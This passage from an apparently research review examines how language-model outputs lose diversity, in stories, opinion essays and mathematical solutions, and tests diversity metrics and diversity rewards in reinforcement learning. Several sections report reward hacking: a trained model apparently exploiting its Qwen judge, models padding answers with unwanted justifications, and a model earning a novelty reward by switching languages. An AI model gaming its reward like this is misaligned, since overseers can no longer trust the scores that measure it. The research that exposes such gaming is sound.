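The methods are nearly as good as a second person at separating human stories from models' stories. They are much less reliable at deciding which of two models came closer to a human story. Two of the three methods did no better than guessing at this, though on only 11 triplets. The methods also aren't independent of each other, because all three used GPT-5. When GPT-5 acted as a judge, its instructions mentioned style and setting, which the human judges had to ignore. Style has less influence on the embedded summaries, because most of it is removed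 before the text is encoded.

When stories were compared using embeddings of their summaries, most models' stories were closer to another story by the same model than to one from another source 80% to 90% of the time. Human stories were closer to another person's story than to a model's 30.8% of the time. Chance would be 50%, so human stories were usually closer to a model's story than to each other.

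Simple geometry can produce this result. If human stories were spread evenly around a circle and the models' stories were bunched at the centre, every human story would be one radius away from the models' stories. A randomly chosen second human story would be closer than that only if it lay within 60 degrees in either direction, which would happen a third of the time. The models' stories can therefore be the nearest match for most individual human stories and still have almost no variety.

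However, the result depends on which models are compared. In the triplets where GPT-5 was most confident, human stories matched each other 6.8% of the time against leading models and 50.0% of the time against three small versions of OLMo. Thennal D K and Hatzel infer that leading models' stories have moved closer to the centre of human storytelling, while the small models' stories are repetitive but lie away from that centre.

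Asking the models to make each new story as different as possible from the earlier ones barely changed the overall pattern. Raising the temperature helped only the OLMo version that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning, and its stories still rarely resembled human ones.

### Essays reduced to their arguments

The argument is the natural unit for comparing opinion essays. For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 essays from 195 debates in the New York Times and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the Boston Review, and had five models write essays on the same questions. Gemini 3 Flash extracted one main argument and a list of supporting arguments from every essay, then rated each pair from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two ratings counted as a match. On 100 pairs of main arguments,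 the resulting match and non-match labels agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

An argument is unique if nothing else in its group matches it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculated the expected share of unique arguments in samples of equal size m:

unique rate = average over i of C(N − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) ÷ C(N − 1, m − 1)

Here N is the size of the group, dᵢ is the number of arguments that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If three of five arguments match one another and the other two match none, the unique rate with m = 5 is 2/5 = 0.40. With m = 3, each of the three matching arguments, when sampled, has a 1/6 chance of appearing without its matches, so the rate is (3 × 1/6 + 2) ÷ 5 = 0.50.

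| Unique arguments | People | Models, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Main, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |

For example, when asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made the same argument, and others wrote about religious ritual or the history of advertising.

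The contrast in main arguments is probably somewhat exaggerated, for two reasons. First, the models wrote several essays per debate, but the comparison used one representative argument from each model. Suppose each of the five models makes a shared argument in 60% of its essays and its own argument in the other 40%. The representative argument would be the shared one for every model, so none would be unique. If one essay were picked at random from each model instead, about 42% of the arguments would be unique. Second, editors invited the human writers and presumably wanted people who disagreed. Five randomly chosen people might well have repeated each other more.

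Kim and colleagues' comparison of supporting arguments is a useful second test because it covers only essays that made the same main argument. The models still repeated each other far more than people did. This may be partly because people tended to cite specific cases such as Hurricane Sandy, while models tended to make general statements, which are more likely to match one another.

When the researchers told the models to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the unique rate for main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, which put Gemini above the human writers. But Gemini's essays covered only 55% of the distinct arguments that people had made, and the other models' essays covered slightly less.

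A coarser unit, such as the position each essay takes, would have hidden the collapse altogether. In the debates with two clear sides, 56.1% of the models' essays were in favour, 34.5% were against and 9.4% were neutral. For people, the shares were 49.7%, 43.1% and 7.2%. The effective number of positions is 2.49 for the models and 2.46 for people, which makes the models look marginally more diverse. These shares pool all the debates, so they would look the same even if every model took the same side in each debate.

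Diversity can also be measured by the order of paragraphs, and it narrowed there too. In the New York Times debates, models followed a supporting paragraph with a proposal 29.4% of the time, while people did so 12.3% of the time. Asking models for varied essays changed their arguments much more than their paragraph order.

Kim and colleagues also found a possible reason for the repetition. Two reward models trained on human preferences scored human essays with common arguments higher than those with unique ones in 67% and 75% of debates. Preference tuning with such a reward model could push a language model towards common arguments. Common arguments may also often be better, since a language model scoring argument quality rated them higher in 62% of debates.

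## Mathematical solutions: different wording, same strategy

As with computer programs, a machine can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so researchers can discard wrong solutions and compare only the correct ones. They still have to decide what counts as a difference. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two solvers apply the quadratic formula, one writing out every step and the other simplifying at once. A third factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3). All three texts differ, but only the third uses a different method.

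In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the term "approach-level diversity" for variation in the strategies behind correct solutions to the same problem. They found that common metrics often fail to detect it, and that training can keep these metrics high even as a model uses fewer strategies.

### What counts as a different approach

Under their definition, two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

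- Mathematical tools: the techniques, such as algebra or geometry.
- Structural definitions: how the solver sets up the problem, for example by defining an auxiliary function or by substituting directly.
- Representational viewpoint: how the solver looks at the problem, for example in coordinates or as a figure without them.

To test whether people could apply this, Lee and colleagues took 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and chose four pairs of correct model-written solutions for each. They labeled half of the 80 pairs as sharing an approach. Two annotators with engineering-related degrees then judged each pair and agreed 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 91% on algebra but only 67% on geometry and on counting and probability, so the boundary between approaches is much less clear in some fields. The researchers settled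 the disputed pairs themselves.

### Shared set-up and rewording

They first compared the labels with cosine distance between embeddings and bigram distance (one minus the share of bigrams two solutions have in common). Both metrics sometimes overstated diversity and sometimes understated it. In one example, solutions A and B both use the discriminant (the part of the quadratic formula under the root sign) but handle the algebra differently, while B and C use different methods but similar notation. The metrics rated A and B as more diverse than B and C.

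One cause is text that most correct solutions share regardless of approach, such as restated conditions, common first steps and the answer format. To measure this overlap, the researchers calculated the share of correct solutions to the same problem that contain each word in a solution, then averaged the results. The median across problems was 61.2%, which somewhat overstates the shared set-up because it also counts ordinary words like "the". Both metrics were much worse at separating approaches on problems with above-median overlap.

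The other cause is rewording. The researchers wrote three reworded versions of each solution without changing its approach. Small changes, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to put solutions that shared an approach further apart than original solutions that used different approaches.

Together, the two causes can reverse a ranking, as rewording did with the metaphors about time. A change of method may affect only a few lines, while a change of notation affects the whole text.

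### Telling two approaches from three

For larger tests, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group the correct solutions to each problem by approach, with instructions to merge groups when in doubt. This judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It got only two wrong among the 64 pairs on which both annotators had agreed, but matched the researchers' decision on just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. The judge is therefore reliable on clear cases, but its counts depend on how it treats borderline ones.

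The study also needed problems that can be solved in several ways. GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches to each problem, a small model tried to carry them out, and GPT-5.2 checked that the successful ones were distinct. About a third of the MATH training problems had at least three distinct approaches that worked, as did 49% of the harder problems in OlympiadBench, but only 9 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, the collection of school problems, did. A model that always solves a GSM8K problem the same way may not have collapsed, because there may be only one sensible way to solve it.

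The test compares two sets of four correct solutions, one of which contains one more approach than the other, and measures how often a metric gives the set with more approaches the higher score. The researchers tried five metrics: bigram distance, self-BLEU, cosine distance, the share of distinct equations, and RPD, which uses a language model to split solutions into steps and compares the embeddings of the steps. All five did well when comparing one approach with two, but much worse when comparing two with three or three with four.

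As with the Wikipedia topics, much of this drop comes from how few pairs change:

| Comparison | How the four solutions divide | Pairs with the same approach, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| One approach against two | 4 against 2 + 2 | 6 against 2 |
| Two against three | 2 + 2 against 2 + 1 + 1 | 2 against 1 |
| Three against four | 2 + 1 + 1 against 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 against 0 |

Four of the six pairs change in the first comparison but only one changes in each of the other two, so the expected difference in mean pairwise distance is a quarter as large there. Suppose a metric puts a pair with different approaches further apart than a pair with the same approach 70% of the time. If the distances are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the metric will rank the sets correctly about 80% of the time in the first comparison and 58% in the other two.

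Lee and colleagues blame the distances, not the averaging, because the metrics also made many errors on single pairs. On those pairs, cosine distance was the weakest metric for each of the three models that wrote the solutions, and RPD did no better than counting bigrams. The arithmetic suggests that both matter, because a distance that is only fairly good on single pairs becomes nearly useless once most pairs already differ.

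Cosine distance also weakened in the finer comparisons with all four of the other encoders the researchers tried. Two of these were built for computer code and can handle long, technical texts.

### Rewarding varied text

Errors in a metric matter more when the metric becomes a training target. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a checker tests the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. GRPO, a common version, compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. Like preference tuning, this can narrow what a model produces, so some researchers add a reward for diversity. Lee and colleagues tested three:

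- Embedding distance (a method called DQO). The reward is the logarithm of the determinant of the embeddings' similarity matrix, which is larger when the vectors point in more varied directions.
- Text difference (one version of a method called DIVER). Each correct solution earns one minus its BLEU overlap with the others, averaged over them.
- Distinct equations (another version of DIVER). Each correct solution earns the share of its equations that appear in no other solution.

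They measured the result as expected coverage, the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions. If a model has written M correct solutions and nᵢ of them use approach i, then

coverage = Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) ÷ C(M, 16)], summed over the approaches

where C again counts combinations and the fraction is the probability that approach i is missing from a random 16. Suppose 30 of 32 correct solutions use one approach and two use another. The rarer one is missing with probability (16 × 15) ÷ (32 × 31) = 0.24, so coverage is 1 + 0.76 = 1.76. The effective number of approaches would be only 1.26. Coverage thus gives a lot of credit for rare approaches, and a large fall means that some have almost disappeared.

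The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models with three and seven billion parameters on MATH for 100 steps. They measured coverage on 150 problems that every version of the smaller model solved at least 16 times in 64 attempts. GPT-5.2 was the judge unless the table names Claude Sonnet 5.

| Reward | 3B, main run | 3B, average of three runs | 3B, main run, Claude as judge | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
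| Untrained model | 2.30 | – | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| Correctness only | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Plus embedding distance | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Plus text difference | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Plus distinct equations | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.57 |

Training reduced coverage in every case, and none of the diversity rewards reliably prevented it. The equation reward did slightly better than ordinary training in the main run of the 3B model. Over three runs, its lead shrank to 0.05, less than the usual variation between runs, and it scored below ordinary training when Claude was the judge. At 7B it did clearly worse than ordinary training. The text reward's low score at 3B is also less certain than it looks, because Claude found almost as many approaches with that reward as with ordinary training. There is good evidence that these rewards fail to preserve strategies, but only weak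 evidence that they make the narrowing worse.

Coverage counts only correct solutions, so wrong answers can't explain the untrained model's lead, though muddled reasoning that happened to reach the right answer might explain some of it. The 150 problems also come from the same collection the models trained on, so the narrowing could be smaller on new problems.

With both DIVER rewards, the quantity they reward held up during training while coverage fell. To see how, let α be the share of pairs with the same approach, and let d_same and d_diff be the average text differences for pairs with the same approach and with different ones. Then

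text difference = α × d_same + (1 − α) × d_diff

Suppose α rises from 0.6 to 0.7 because the model uses fewer approaches. If d_same rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and d_diff from 0.65 to 0.67, the total still rises from 0.56 to 0.62. Something like this happened between steps 25 and 100, when text difference was increasing. Lee and colleagues attribute 80.6% of the increase to solutions with the same approach moving further apart. That share is high partly because a narrow model produces mostly pairs of solutions that share an approach. For the equation reward, too, variety rose sharply among solutions with the same approach and stayed fairly stable in sets that mixed two approaches.

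This is direct evidence that a model can score as diverse even after its behaviour has narrowed. As with the one-image-per-class generator, the score stayed high because the metric didn't measure the kind of variation that had disappeared.

Researchers still use these metrics to report results. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) scores correct solutions by distinct equations, n-grams and embeddings. On problems from MATH, a comparison model trained for diversity scored 0.99 for distinct equations, against 0.42 for the base model. Its embedding score was also higher (0.089 against 0.049), but its n-gram score was lower (0.33 against 0.48). Eight correct solutions to one problem are unlikely to share almost no equations unless their notation varies, so the 0.99 may be a poor measure of how much their methods differ.

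### Rewarding what a judge calls different

If a language model can recognize different approaches, its judgments can be used as the reward. Lee and colleagues tried this with the 3B model. A commercial judge would have been expensive during training, so they used an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and kept GPT-5.2 for an independent check. The Qwen judge grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach, and each solution earned a bonus that shrank with the size n of its group (1/√n in the main version). With that bonus, eight correct solutions earn 2.83 in total if they all share an approach, 4 if they form two groups of four, and 8 if they are all different.

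| Training | Coverage, Qwen judge | Coverage, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Correctness only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Bonus of √(3/(n + 2)) | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

GPT-5.2 counted fewer approaches after each of the three versions than after ordinary training, by about 0.3 or more. It counted more approaches than Qwen in the first two rows but fewer in the last three. A difference in strictness alone wouldn't reverse the order, so the reversal suggests that the trained model learned to produce differences that Qwen counts and GPT-5.2 doesn't, as it would if it were exploiting Qwen as a judge.

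The exploitation was limited, though. Even by Qwen's count, only one version noticeably beat ordinary training, and only by 0.08, so the reward largely failed at its own target too. The experiment used one small model, and a stronger judge might be harder to exploit.

### What several approaches are worth

More approaches are useful if they help a model find the right answer. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving models written plans and building sets of 16 solutions that followed one, two or four of those plans. They kept the average quality of a single solution the same across sets, then took the most common final answer in each set.

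| Model | One plan | Two plans | Four plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |

Spreading attempts across different plans helps because solutions that follow the same plan tend to fail together. Suppose one plan works 80% of the time and another never works. If we pick one plan at random and use it for all four attempts, at least one attempt is correct 50% of the time, compared with 96% if we try each plan twice. The average attempt is equally accurate in both cases.

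The plans in this test came from GPT-5.2, and the problems all had several workable approaches. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, going from one plan to four raised accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 67.4% to 69.8%. The model must also be able to carry out the plans. In another experiment, the researchers trained one copy of a model to give three approaches per answer and another to give one approach in three formats. The first copy was 11.7 points more accurate on problems whose approaches the model could carry out. On 30 problems whose alternative approaches it could not carry out, the difference was 3.5 points, which could be chance.

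### Studies that report success

Other groups report that training can preserve or widen variety. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that a trained classifier labels as different from it. Hu and colleagues give more weight to correct solutions whose strategy a language model classifies as rare. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for correct solutions to which the model itself assigns low probability. *DyJR* (2026) discourages a model from moving away from correct solutions it recently generated, rather than rewarding diversity directly.

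These studies measured success in different ways. In the table, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

| Study | Measure | Starting model | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, open requests, 8B | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Li and colleagues, mathematics, 4B | Pass@128 | 50.2% | 53.4% | 61.0% |
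| Hu and colleagues, mathematics, 7B | Average pass@k up to k = 64 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Fu and colleagues, 7B | Strategies among eight correct solutions | – | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| *DyJR*, 4B | Strategies among 16 solutions, right or wrong | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Pass@k is a good measure of whether extra attempts help, but it doesn't measure how many strategies a model uses. A model with one strategy that works 30% of the time reaches 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% after eight independent attempts, while one that tries several strategies and succeeds 10% of the time reaches only 57%. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training raised the 3B model's pass@32 on OlympiadBench from 60.3% to 64.4% while coverage on the other problems fell. With the 1/n judge bonus, pass@32 reached 66.2% and coverage fell further, so this failed experiment would have counted as a success by the measure used in the second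 and third rows.

The same caution applies to training-free methods. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (Lamont, Walder and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pushes a diffusion language model's outputs apart during generation. At a temperature of 1, this raised pass@16 on 200 GSM8K problems from 81.3% to as much as 87.9%. Very few GSM8K problems seem to allow three approaches, so the method may mainly stop the model from repeating the same mistake, which is useful but doesn't widen its range of strategies.

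Hu and colleagues also made a more direct check. For 20 hard competition problems, they collected human solutions, merged those with the same idea into one method, and matched the model's correct solutions to these methods. The trained model covered more of the human methods than the starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, up from two. This is encouraging, and people defined the methods. But if each of the four differences were a coin flip, all four would favour the trained model one time in 16. The comparison also leaves out ordinary reinforcement learning, and a model that solves a problem more often has more correct solutions to match.

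Hu and colleagues' result therefore doesn't clearly contradict the failure of the other judge reward, even though the two rewards are similar. They used a judge about ten times the size of the 7B model they were training, which may have made it harder to exploit. Using an independent judge to count the approaches in the trained model's solutions would show whether the larger judge was enough to prevent exploitation.

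DARLING's results on open-ended requests are stronger. At 8B, it produced more than twice as many distinct answers as ordinary training, and at 70B it raised the number from the starting model's 2.95 to 4.26. Ordinary training at 70B reduced the number to 2.31, but an n-gram measure would have shown diversity increasing, because the share of distinct four-word runs rose from 91.7% to 94.6%.

However, the classifier used in training learned from the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses for scoring, so a model that exploited the first could also exploit the second. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and doesn't want to hear the reasoning. Before training, the model answers Amazon all four times. After training, it answers Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, which is clearly more varied. But each answer now includes a long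 justification that the user didn't want, and the researchers count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ. The model may have learned both to vary its suggestions and to add material that makes repeated suggestions look different.

Replacing the classifier with a reward for four-word sequences that appear in no other answer reduced the number of distinct answers to open-ended requests from 5.49 to 3.59. In mathematics, the model often earned this reward by switching languages or commenting on how difficult the problem was, and its accuracy on single attempts was lower than with ordinary training.

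Fu and colleagues avoided the problem of a shared judge, because their reward uses only the model's own probabilities and the correctness of the answer:

bonus = −Σ p(o) log p(o), summed over correct solutions o

They then counted strategies in exactly eight correct solutions per method on each of 441 problems, so higher accuracy couldn't raise the count. The gain of 0.37 strategies shrank only to 0.31 with a second encoder and to 0.34 when they compared solutions of similar length. This is good evidence that the method preserves more strategies than ordinary training does, but without a count for the starting model, it doesn't show that training added any.

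Fu and colleagues' measurement also complicates the case against embeddings. They grouped solutions by cosine distance, which Lee and colleagues found unreliable, but they first removed the final answers and set the cut-off using pairs that two mathematics annotators had labelled. On held-out pairs, the groupings mostly matched the annotators' decisions, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. An encoder may therefore be usable for counting strategies if it is calibrated for that purpose, although nobody has compared the two procedures on the same solutions.

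In *DyJR*, the new method preserves more strategy diversity than ordinary training but less than the base model has. Of 50 problems, 78% had at least two strategies with the base model, 12% after ordinary training and 58% with the new method. The counts include coherent but wrong strategies, which could favour the base model, and they depend on a single judge.

When the possible strategies are known, a fixed list can replace the open-ended judge. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) does this for industrial optimization problems, using a list of three strategies and giving successful solutions a larger bonus if their strategy is less common. Rewording alone shouldn't earn the larger bonus, but a new strategy outside the list wouldn't earn it either.
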